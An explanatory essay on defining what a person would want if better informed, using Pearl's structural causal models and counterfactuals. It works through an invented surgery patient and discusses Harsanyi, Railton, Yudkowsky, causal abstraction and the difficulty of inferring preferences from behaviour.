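# Using structural causal models and counterfactuals to define what a person would want if better informed

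## The question and the tools: informed wants, causal models and counterfactuals

People want things partly because of what they believe, and some of what they believe is false. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have therefore tried to define a person's good, or the goal an AI system should serve on her behalf, by what she would want if she had better information, reasoned more carefully or took more time. This informed want is called her *volition*, as opposed to what she wants now, and *idealization* is the change from her actual conditions to these better ones. Separately, since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl has given exact mathematical definitions to sentences about what would have happened under other circumstances. His causal models are an obvious candidate for making "what she would want if she knew" computable.

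Suppose a patient, Ana, has agreed to an operation. She believes that 5% of patients who have it suffer a serious complication, but the true rate is 20%. What would she want if she knew? Some patients would go ahead anyway, because the complication does not frighten them much, and some would back out. Ana's consent at 5% is fairly weak evidence about which sort of patient she is, since plenty of people would take a 5% risk and refuse a 20% one.

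Asking what a person would want if better informed is useful only if information can change wants, and at least sometimes it does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for how AI systems should handle changing preferences, draws on its authors' earlier finding that inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about education, and that correcting the theories changed those preferences.

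### Informed wants in Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky

In his 1982 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi used informed wants to repair a form of utilitarianism. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, but he thought it absurd that we should owe people as much help with their unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. So he separated manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in behaviour, including any that come from factual error, careless logic or strong passing emotion. True preferences are the ones a person would have "if he had all the relevant factual information", reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. Ana's consent is a manifest preference based on a factual error, and nobody can tell yet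 whether it is also a true one.

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) described the idealized person in more detail. He imagines giving an actual individual, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends. Railton calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

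The account refers to A's position because A+ has different needs. For instance, A may badly need more information, while A+ has no use for it. Defining A's good directly by what A+ wants would therefore commit the conditional fallacy, which Robertson (2003) explains in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*. Even the repaired account has critics, including Zhuang (2025) in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

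Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. The full proposal concerns the combined volition of humankind, which is what we would want if we had more knowledge, thought more quickly, were closer to our own ideals and had spent longer maturing together. For a single person, Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that takes in knowledge of the person's brain state, "does . . . something complicated", and outputs an account of the volition. He calls the complicated part the *dynamic* and does not specify it. Informed wants have remained a possible goal for AI since then. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) includes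 the option that an AI system should do what its user would want it to do if rational and informed.

These definitions serve different ends. The LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author pointed out that philosophers such as Railton are trying to say what a person's good *is*, which calls for a clear answer in every case, whereas Yudkowsky wants a technique by which an AI could find it out well enough. Both aims require evaluating a sentence of the form "if this person had known X, he would have wanted Y". The definitions of Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky all rest on such a sentence, which is called a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would follow if something that is not the case were true.

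None of the three gives a procedure for working out whether the conditional is true. Railton comes closest. He holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of his constitution, his tastes, his capacity to acquire new ones and the effects of the drinks on offer, not because the conditional is true. In a footnote he adds that a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, combined with the facts about A, could ground the counterfactuals directly, without the imaginary A+. A structural causal model is a way to write down such a theory.

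### A causal model of Ana

In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) builds a structural causal model from a set U of background factors, a set V of variables that the model explains, one equation for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(u) over the background factors. Each equation gives a variable's value from its direct causes and the background factors. Once the background factors are fixed, the equations determine every variable in V. A setting U = u therefore picks out a single member of a population (University of Edinburgh course slides), and P(u) describes how individuals differ.

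A model of patients like Ana needs only four equations. The numbers are invented.

- I = 1 if someone tells the patient the true complication rate, and I = 0 if nobody does. A background factor decides which.
- B is the rate the patient believes. B = 5% when I = 0, and B = 20% when I = 1.
- W is the weight the patient puts on avoiding a complication. Another background factor, independent of the one behind I, sets it anywhere from 0 to 400, with every value equally likely.
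- C is the choice. The patient chooses surgery when W × B is below 10, and otherwise declines.

One can read 10 as the operation's value to the patient and W as how bad a complication would be on the same scale. W × B is then the harm she expects, and she goes ahead when it is less than the benefit.

An intervention, do(I = 1), replaces the equation for I with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this a "mini-surgery". Under do(I = 0), every patient believes the figure is 5%, and the 50% of the population with W below 200 choose surgery. Under do(I = 1), every patient believes it is 20%, the cut-off drops to W = 50, and 12.5% choose surgery.

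Observing patients who already know the true rate is no substitute for intervening, because those patients may differ from the rest. Suppose the model is changed so that only patients with W above 200 look up the rate. No informed patient then chooses surgery, since even the least worried among them expects a harm of just over 40. A researcher who compared informed with uninformed patients would conclude that learning the true rate deters everyone from surgery. Yet telling everyone the rate would still leave 12.5% choosing surgery, as before, because do(I = 1) removes the link from W to I and leaves the link from B to C intact. Pearl illustrates the mistake with a patient who avoids the doctor to lower the probability that he is seriously ill.

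### What Ana would have chosen

A statement about Ana herself requires a counterfactual, because an intervention on a whole population describes only the population. Pearl writes Yₓ(u) for the value Y would have had for individual u if X had been x. He defines it as the solution for Y when the model's equation for X is replaced by the constant x and u is kept the same. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes this as two parallel worlds, one real and one hypothetical, linked by shared background factors.

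Volition concerns what a person would have decided if informed, not what we can infer from the decision they made. Pearl draws this distinction using a well-known pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we take Kennedy's death as given and draw an inference from it. In the second, we go back, change what Oswald does and work out what follows, including whether Kennedy dies. Similarly, with "If Ana did know the true rate, she doesn't much mind complications", we take her consent as given and infer that W is below 50. With "If Ana had known the true rate, she would have declined", we leave her consent open and run her decision again.

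In practice nobody knows Ana's u. Pearl's procedure for that situation has three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Use the evidence about the individual to update the probabilities of the background factors. Nobody told Ana the true rate, and she chose surgery. So W × 5% is below 10, and W lies between 0 and 200, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for I with I = 1.
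3. *Prediction.* Recompute with the updated background factors. B is now 20%, so Ana chooses surgery only if W is below 50. The range from 0 to 50 is a quarter of the range from 0 to 200.

C₁ is the choice Ana would make under do(I = 1). Since P(C₁ = surgery | I = 0, C = surgery) = 50/200 = 25%, she would most likely not want the operation.

The 25% measures an outsider's ignorance of Ana's W, not indecision on her part, since each value of W gives one answer. If her W is 30, learning the truth raises her expected harm from 1.5 to 6, and she has the operation either way. If her W is 120, it raises her expected harm from 6 to 24, and she backs out. This assumes that what she would do is fixed rather than random. Wu and Wang (2026) make explicit in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that one has to assume this to speak of what an individual would have done. Yudkowsky's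 term *spread* covers both ignorance and chance. It applies to any volition that is hard to predict, whether from real randomness, missing knowledge or computational difficulty. The difference matters for an AI system acting on Ana's behalf, since asking her another question can reduce ignorance but not chance.

Yudkowsky describes much the same operation in a comment on crazy88's post. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An accurate model of him will predict that he drinks it, but we would want an AI to give him water. Yudkowsky proposes separating the man's values from his factual beliefs, replacing his picture of the world with the AI's, and running his decision again. He also warns that an accurate model of a person would be messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it would take more than a single cut and a forward run. In Ana's model the values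 and beliefs are already separate, because B and W are different variables, and this is the example's largest simplification of real people.

### Why the answer is 25% and not 12.5%

Both numbers come from the same model and the same intervention. They differ in whom they are about. The population contains three kinds of patient:

| W | Choice if not told | Choice if told | Share of all patients | Share of patients who chose surgery untold |
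|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | surgery | surgery | 12.5% | 25% |
| 50 to 200 | surgery | no surgery | 37.5% | 75% |
| 200 to 400 | no surgery | no surgery | 50% | 0% |

A hospital manager who plans to correct the leaflet and wonders how many operations to schedule needs the 12.5%. Half of the patients behind that figure would have refused even at a 5% risk, and Ana, by accepting, has shown that she is not one of them. To use 12.5% for her would be to throw away the one thing she has told us about her values. (Had she not yet decided, and had we no other evidence, 12.5% would be the right number for her too.)

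More evidence would change the probability again. Suppose Ana once turned down a different operation that offered her the same benefit and that she thought had a 10% complication rate. Then W × 10% was at least 10, so W is at least 100. Together with her present consent, this places W between 100 and 200, and the probability that she would still want surgery at 20% falls to zero. We could not have learned this by changing the population figure. Anyone who appeals to a person's volition claims to speak for that person, and so has to condition on what is known about her, including the choice that the information might overturn.

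Wu and Wang sort causal questions by the information they require, partly to prevent a mistake statisticians know well, which is using a population average to support a claim about an individual. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the outcome by 0.1 on average in a group of ten. That average alone doesn't justify treating all ten, because the treatment may raise the outcome by 1 for five of them and lower it by 0.8 for the other five. They also discuss the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who would say yes with a message, among those who would say no without it. If "yes" means declining the operation, Ana's 75% chance of changing her mind is a persuasion rate.

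The individual question differs in meaning and is also harder to answer from data. A trial that told a random half of patients the true rate would recover the 50% and the 12.5%. Without a further assumption, it would give only a range that includes the 25%, because no patient is both told and untold.

### What a definition has to supply

A definition of volition need not include a way to measure W. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, the definition of a counterfactual should be exact, and estimating it is a separate problem. But an exact definition needs a model, an intervention, a rule for what stays the same and an output to read off.

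Defining what a person would want if better informed depends mostly on the causal model. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* notes that counterfactual questions generally have no answer without a complete model, including its background factors. Harsanyi offers no model, Railton suggests one by referring to facts about a person's constitution and circumstances, and Yudkowsky hopes that an AI will build one from a brain.

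The *intervention* must be specific, and "better informed" is not. Ana's surgeon could tell her the figure, or she could read the studies, or she could spend an afternoon with someone who had the complication. In Pearl's theory, an instruction to do one thing or another is undefined unless it says which. His example is diners who regret their choice of restaurant and wish they had asked the taxi driver for either of the other two in town. One driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3. The rest go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2, so 80% of customers end up at restaurant 1 and 10% at each of the others. If restaurant 1 is ruled out, scaling up the overall frequencies sends half the customers to each remaining restaurant, but if each driver keeps to his own habits, 90% go to restaurant 2. The consequences of asking for "either of the other two" therefore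 depend on how the drivers would choose. Likewise, the consequences of Ana being "better informed" depend on how she would be informed. Harsanyi's "all the relevant factual information" leaves this open too, because it doesn't specify what is relevant.

In ordinary talk, we supply the *rule for what stays the same* without noticing. Pearl's rule is to keep the background factors and every equation except the one that the intervention replaces. On David Lewis's alternative account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the antecedent holds. Kit Fine objected that, under Lewis's account, if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, the world most like ours would be one in which somebody had disconnected the wire, so that no war followed. Pearl replies that pressing the button doesn't involve disconnecting the wire. If similarity were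 the only test, one could also argue that, had someone told Ana the true rate, she would have misheard it and gone ahead, since that world is most like the actual one.

A more serious rival to Pearl's reading, called "backtracking", keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, compare the two readings using two production lines that stop whenever a common signal is on. Both lines have stopped, and the question is whether the second would have run if the first had kept running. On Pearl's reading, we intervene on the first line alone, so the signal is still on and the second line stays stopped. On the backtracking reading, the first line can have kept running only because the signal was off, in which case the second ran too. Both answers are correct on their own assumptions, and Liu and colleagues say that the choice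 between them depends on what one is asking.

The two readings can give Ana opposite advice. In the version of the model where only patients with W above 200 look up the true rate, Pearl's reading keeps Ana's own W, tells her the rate, and gives a 25% chance that she still wants surgery. On the backtracking reading, she could have known the rate only by being a patient with W above 200, and such a patient always declines. This is a fair account of how an informed Ana might have come about, but a poor account of what Ana wants, because it replaces her with someone more anxious. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that he could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, but Fred would object. Pearl's rule therefore looks like the better default for volition, though it leaves open whether the information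 may also affect Ana's choice by changing her values.

The last item is the *output*, which in the calculation above was C, the choice. Harsanyi asks for preferences, which contain more than a single choice, and Railton asks what the informed person would want the uninformed one to want. Using W as the output would be a mistake in this model. W does not depend on I or B, so it is the same before and after do(I = 1). Ana's volition would then never differ from what she already wants, however wrong she is about the operation.

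## Describing a person as a causal model: which variable stands for what they want

Ana's model has one variable for what she believes (B), one for how much she minds a complication (W) and one for what she chooses (C). These variables were given because the example is invented. With a real patient, the modeller has only her behaviour, her words and her brain to work from, and must decide what the variables are. One variable must represent the values she keeps when the intervention changes her beliefs, and another must represent what she wants afterwards. If the modeller gets either one wrong, the model will give the wrong volition even if the calculation is correct.

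### Four candidates for what Ana wants

Suppose Ana's W is 120, but 80 of that comes from a dread of hospitals left over from a bad stay in childhood, and she thinks the dread is silly. She has also told the surgeon that complications don't worry her, mainly to seem brave.

The easiest candidate to observe is Ana's choice, C. On the economists' view of "revealed preferences", her consent shows that she wants the operation. With a W of 120, she would decline if told the true rate, so C changes with her information, which makes it a good output. It is a poor record of her values because her consent depended partly on the 5%.

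Ana's stated judgement is that complications don't worry her. Statements can express things that no choice in the clinic could, such as what she would want for herself in a position she isn't in, and Railton's account needs a judgement of that kind. But vanity is one cause of what she says here, and statements also depend on beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people who compare pairs of AI behaviours so that developers can train a system on their verdicts. In one of its illustrations, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer way round, and preferring the cliff road makes sense only for someone who trusts the car. In the paper's human study, priming people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences they stated. Ana's statements may therefore need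 the same correction for false beliefs as her choices.

A utility function inferred from behaviour is meant to capture what underlies both. In Ana's model this is W, which is weighed against the operation's value of 10. An observer's estimate of W depends on what he thinks Ana believes. If he wrongly assumes that she knows the true rate, he will infer that her W is below 50, when it is really 120, and conclude that information would change nothing.

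Finally, W could stand for the wants Ana endorses on reflection. She disowns her dread, which leaves W at 40. At a 20% risk the expected harm is 8, so an informed Ana who had got over her dread would have the operation, while one who knew the rate but still had the dread would refuse it. Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind seems to favour the endorsed wants. But what Ana would endorse after reflection is itself a counterfactual, and computing it requires another equation that describes how reflection changes W.

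If the definition changes only the person's information, it seems best to let W stand for her values, treat her statements as evidence about W, and define what she would want as the choice C she would make if better informed (or how she would then rank all the options). Endorsed wants belong to a more ambitious idealization, in which W can also change.

### When belief and value are separate variables

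This arrangement works only if someone can change B without changing W. That is an assumption in Ana's model, but it is an empirical claim about a real person. It implies that hearing "20%" changes her estimate of the risk but not how much she would mind the complication, and that therapy for her dread would not change her estimate.

Nothing in a brain is labelled "belief", so it is fair to ask whether a model with the variables B and W describes a brain at all. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) opens with this example. People explain behaviour by neurons firing or by beliefs, desires and intentions, and Beckers and Halpern ask when a causal model of beliefs, desires and intentions faithfully summarises a causal model of neurons.

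Their answer compares two routes. Take a detailed model M_L (of neurons, say), a coarse model M_H (with B, W and C), and a map τ that translates every state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. We can intervene on the neurons, let the detailed model run and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention first and run the coarse model. The summary is faithful if both routes always end in the same place:

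τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here u is a setting of the background factors, and i is an intervention. The function τ_U translates u into the coarse model's terms, and ω does the same for i. The equation must hold for every u and for every i under consideration.

The words "under consideration" matter because whether a coarse model works depends on which interventions are allowed. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements alike, so a coarse model can replace the individual votes with three group totals. This works if the only interventions are running or pulling an advertisement. It fails if someone can also fix voter 3's ballot, because no change to a group total clearly corresponds to that. In the same way, a model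 with B and W only has to be right about the effects of telling Ana things, not about the effects of a blow to her head.

Belief and value might still be hard to separate. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a coarse model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. Both counts describe the grid correctly, but an intervention can't set one and leave the other free, so it has to set them together.

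Suppose some of Ana's neurons contribute both to her estimate of the risk and to her dread of it. Then even if B and W each describe her correctly, do(B = 20%) with W unchanged might not correspond to anything that can happen in her brain. Beckers and Halpern point out that the pixel example avoids this problem if it uses a single variable for the number of black pixels in the two halves combined. The equivalent for Ana would be a single variable for expected harm, W × B. That model might predict her choices well, but it could not express "what she would want with her own values and a true belief".

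The strictest of their definitions, constructive abstraction, excludes such overlaps by assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. They suspect this kind will be the most common in practice, though they don't show that brains satisfy it. They also expect most real summaries to be only roughly right. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) addresses that case.

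Under an earlier, looser definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, two unrelated models can each count as a faithful version of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and the background factors never vary. Someone who only watches a person, and never sees what happens when things change, can therefore attribute almost any beliefs and values to that person.

### Behaviour fits many sets of wants

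Two more patients, Dora and Eli, both choose surgery. Dora has a W of 40 and knows that the complication rate is 20%, so she expects a harm of 8. Eli has a W of 150 and believes that the rate is 5%, so he expects a harm of 7.5. If somebody tells them the true rate, Dora learns nothing and goes ahead, while Eli's expected harm rises to 30 and he refuses.

Watching more choices of the same kind doesn't separate W from B. If we offered Dora and Eli a series of operations with the same complication and different benefits, their answers would let us estimate W × B as precisely as we liked, but not W or B alone. To separate them, we have to ask what Dora and Eli believe, watch a choice where we already know what they believe, or change the belief.

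In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result. They split a person into a *reward function* R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. Together these produce her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether an observer who knows the policy perfectly can work out p and R.

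He can't. Any reward function at all fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Among the pairs that fit are these:

- The planner outputs π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. She wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does. She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she in fact does. She gets everything wrong.
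- The pair is (−p, −R), where (p, R) is the pair we would consider correct and −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same.

In Ana's case, the last of these describes a woman who wants complications, dislikes the operation's benefits, and reliably picks the option she expects to like least. She consents at 5% and refuses at 20%, just as the ordinary Ana with a W of 120 does.

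One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would get rid of these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates a pair. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. But anyone who has π can build the first three pairs with a few extra lines of code, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing two signs also takes only a few lines, so simplicity cannot tell a person's wants from their opposite. (All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Counting running time along with length doesn't change the conclusion.)

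They argue, but do not prove, that the pair we would call reasonable is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, and so capture, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds. Their claim seems plausible, and the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

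Part of the result is harmless to a definition of volition based on the informed choice. Ana's policy covers every situation, including the one in which somebody has told her the true rate, so all the pairs agree about what she would do there. The result still causes two problems. First, nobody has Ana's full policy, so we have to extrapolate from what she did uninformed, and it matters whether she is more like Dora or Eli. Second, Harsanyi and Railton want the person to reason well as well as be informed, which means giving her a better planner and keeping her reward function. The ordinary Ana then declines the operation, while the Ana with reversed signs has it in the hope of a complication. If her reward is for doing whatever she does, the better planner changes nothing, and if her reward is zero everywhere, she has no reason to prefer either option.

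So something other than behaviour has to rule out the bad pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption*, a premise about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Part of it could concern what goes on inside the person's head. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confident manner as a sign that his hand is better. The same action serves opposite wants, but her decision depends on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. A causal model can represent that difference. Someone still has to establish that the variable labelled "estimate of Bob's hand" really is her estimate, which is why June Ku's definition of a person's values includes a rule for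 finding the decision algorithm in a brain.

### Inferring wants from people who make mistakes

A practical response is to allow for only a few kinds of mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider agents who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, under which someone can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Each possible agent has its own utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting and level of random error. Their program applies Pearl's abduction step across these possible agents by calculating how probable the observed behaviour would be for each one and updating by Bayes' rule.

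They tested this on a small street grid with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. One agent sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in, although the other branch was nearer to where it started. This makes sense if it preferred the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. Another agent takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids this donut store, as someone who did foresee the temptation would. But if the noodle shop is closed, the agent may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed, in which case its arrival at the cafe would be evidence that it likes noodles.

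The researchers compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments.

- They told 120 people that the agents knew the area and had favoured the cafe on earlier trips. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it.
- Without that background, 31 people explained the donut trip in their own words and 40 explained the detour. False beliefs and plain preferences now did better than temptation, and people and program agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation.
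- Another 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program put a probability of 59% on the agent preferring the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too, give or take 7 points. A version of the program without temptation concluded that the agent preferred donuts.

The last comparison is weak evidence, since 54% with that margin is compatible with an even split. A larger limitation is that the agents were fictional, so the study measures agreement with onlookers rather than with anyone's actual wants. The researchers list finding a different standard as a priority. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that people and the program might agree because both start from similar assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong.

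Later work has looked for assumptions that are less tied to particular biases. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to cross a grid and reach some treasure quickly. She prefers to see it go left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right. An AI that knows the map, and assumes that she knows it too, will conclude that she values the left edge for its own sake. The observer who took Ana for a well-informed patient made the same mistake. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions to her choices, one for the reward of each step and one for how promising she thinks the robot's final position is. Her false belief affects only the second function. They prove that this method recovers her preferences if a reward function can express them and if she ranks partial routes consistently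 by how she imagines they will continue. The second condition assumes that people don't systematically pick what they least want.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, worry that any list of biases will leave some out. They suggest a general principle called *resource rationality*, on which apparent irrationality is often a sensible use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the time it takes to plan. This principle counts against the reversed pair, since someone who saves time by thinking less is still trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the related idea that biases were optimal for our ancestors. They objected that it would be extremely hard to apply and would wrongly equate human goals with what evolution selected for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that their principle may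 avoid the problem. Resource rationality looks like a good normative assumption, though it doesn't remove the need to make one.

Two other projects vary what the model includes. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes which mental variables a given question requires and adjusts the set as it goes. Earlier researchers fixed the set by hand. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that models its human teacher's mistaken beliefs about what the learner knows. In an in-person study, the learner's feedback led people to teach more informatively.

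Watching a person's choices can miss a lot, even in a very simple setting. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates, while an AI sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then seems to him to succeed 70% of the time, so he behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70% of the time. The paper proves that no method based on the picks alone can tell the two users apart better than guessing.

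Intervening can help the AI detect some biases. If the AI makes an option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased user stops choosing it, but a user with strong confirmation bias who is already nearly certain that the option is good explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can miss a fixed bias, however. For example, a user who sometimes overlooks successes but never misreads a failure reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. It remains an open question whether the AI could detect confirmation bias by observation alone.

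### If wants do not exist until someone asks

All of these methods assume that there is a W to find. Psychologists have long had evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this part of a broader objection. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health, which a bare ranking of options leaves out. Sometimes the construction fails. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. On this view, Ana has no stored number for how bad a complication would be. She has a fear of pain, a job and perhaps children to look after, and she produces a weight when the surgeon asks for one.

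A defender of causal models can accept most of this, because a constructed preference is an effect of other things, and causal models represent effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. Equations for these three stages could replace W, and computing the counterfactual would mean running all three again with the true rate. If the weighing has no result, the model can return "neither", which describes some patients better than a forced yes or no.

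With this choice, the question becomes one of the causes of the answer. If Ana weighs the complication differently when the surgeon mentions it before the benefits, then her volition depends on how the surgeon asks her, and the definition has to specify a way of asking. This is a real drawback, although any definition already has to specify how someone informs her.

They also object that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out. They call informed preferences a partial solution because these don't settle what to do when a person's values themselves change. But they add that such an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their argument is about what to do with Ana's volition once we have it, and it gives no reason to think that the volition can't be defined.

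### Signs of a badly chosen model

No single test shows that B and W are the right variables for a given person. Several can show that they are wrong.

- Two ways of reaching the same belief lead to different choices. If a leaflet and a conversation both leave Ana believing 20%, but she refuses only after the conversation, then B lumps together states that it should keep apart. Beckers and Halpern give the same warning about replacing three variables with their sum when different settings with the same sum have different effects.
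- Correcting one belief disturbs choices that don't depend on it. With a W of 120, Ana should accept an equally valuable operation that she knows has a 3% risk. If she would have accepted it last week and refuses it after hearing about the 20%, then the information has changed W as well as B.
- The answer depends on wording. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions alone can change how people assess their own values. Where that happens, the question belongs in the model.
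- The model needs a lot of random error. Without temptation, the program of Evans and colleagues had to treat the trip to the cafe as noise. Frequent "noise" in one direction suggests a missing variable.
- The person never makes a mistake. If everything she does is ideal by the model's lights, the modeller has probably defined her wants as whatever she does.
- Nothing counts against the reversed version. A modeller can flip the signs of the values and of the decision rule and ask which observation or stated assumption favours the original. If he can't name one, only the labels make his model look right.

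Accurate prediction of present behaviour is weak evidence for a model. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. A better test is whether the model predicts what people do after someone corrects their beliefs. A model that gives Dora and Eli the same values and beliefs predicts both of their present choices correctly, but it mispredicts what Eli does after he hears the true rate.

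## Choosing the intervention that counts as being better informed

In Ana's model, better information was a single switch, I, which gave her the true complication rate and nothing else. A real patient learns from someone, in particular words, and usually picks up other things at the same time. So the modeller must decide which part of the model to change, which truth to tell the patient, and what else would then have been different. These decisions can greatly change the answer, even when people agree about Ana's values.

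### Telling Ana or changing what she believes

The intervention could act on I, so that somebody tells Ana the rate. It could act on B, so that she believes the rate, however that comes about. Or it could change how she reasons from her beliefs. The first two have the same result in the simple model, because every patient who hears 20% believes 20%.

Suppose instead that Ana only half trusts her surgeon, and that hearing "20%" moves her estimate from 5% to 12.5%. She then has the operation if her W is below 80. We already know from her consent that W is between 0 and 200, so the probability that she has it is 80/200, or 40%. If we set her belief to 20%, the probability is 25%, as before. The two answers differ because her W may be between 50 and 80, in which case she would refuse the operation if she fully believed the surgeon's figure, but goes ahead because she doesn't.

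Harsanyi and Railton ask about a person who *has* the information, which favours intervening on her belief rather than on what she is told. It would be odd if the surgery were good for Ana because she wrongly distrusts an honest surgeon. But someone deciding what to say to her tomorrow needs to know how she would respond to hearing it, given her distrust.

Neither intervention corrects bad reasoning. Suppose the operation has two stages, each with an independent 20% risk of the complication, and Ana knows this but assumes that the overall risk is also 20%. The chance of at least one complication is really 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Ana already has the facts, so the modeller has to replace the equation by which she combines them. If she calculated the risk correctly, she would have the operation only if her W were below about 28, which has a probability of 14%. Harsanyi requires careful reasoning as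 well as information, so his definition needs interventions on both. Other cases are harder than arithmetic. If Ana minds a harm that she chose to risk more than one that happens to her without her choosing it, a modeller who "corrects" this may be changing her values.

### Why a belief rarely changes alone

The intervention do(B = 20%) changes only Ana's estimate and whatever that estimate affects. Any real conversation would change other things too. If the surgeon admits that the leaflet was wrong, Ana may also start to doubt the surgeon's skill. If that doubt lowers the benefit she expects from 10 to 8, she has the operation only if her W is below 40, and the probability that she has it falls from 25% to 20%.

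Interventionists, who understand causes as things one could manipulate to change their effects, call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several variables at once and *soft* if it influences a variable without fixing its value, as the half-trusted surgeon does. Eronen (2018), in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both, and that researchers don't yet have the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. He adds that control is realistically possible only over groups, and that findings about groups don't license conclusions about individuals. This is a serious difficulty for defining volition, because volition always belongs to a particular person.

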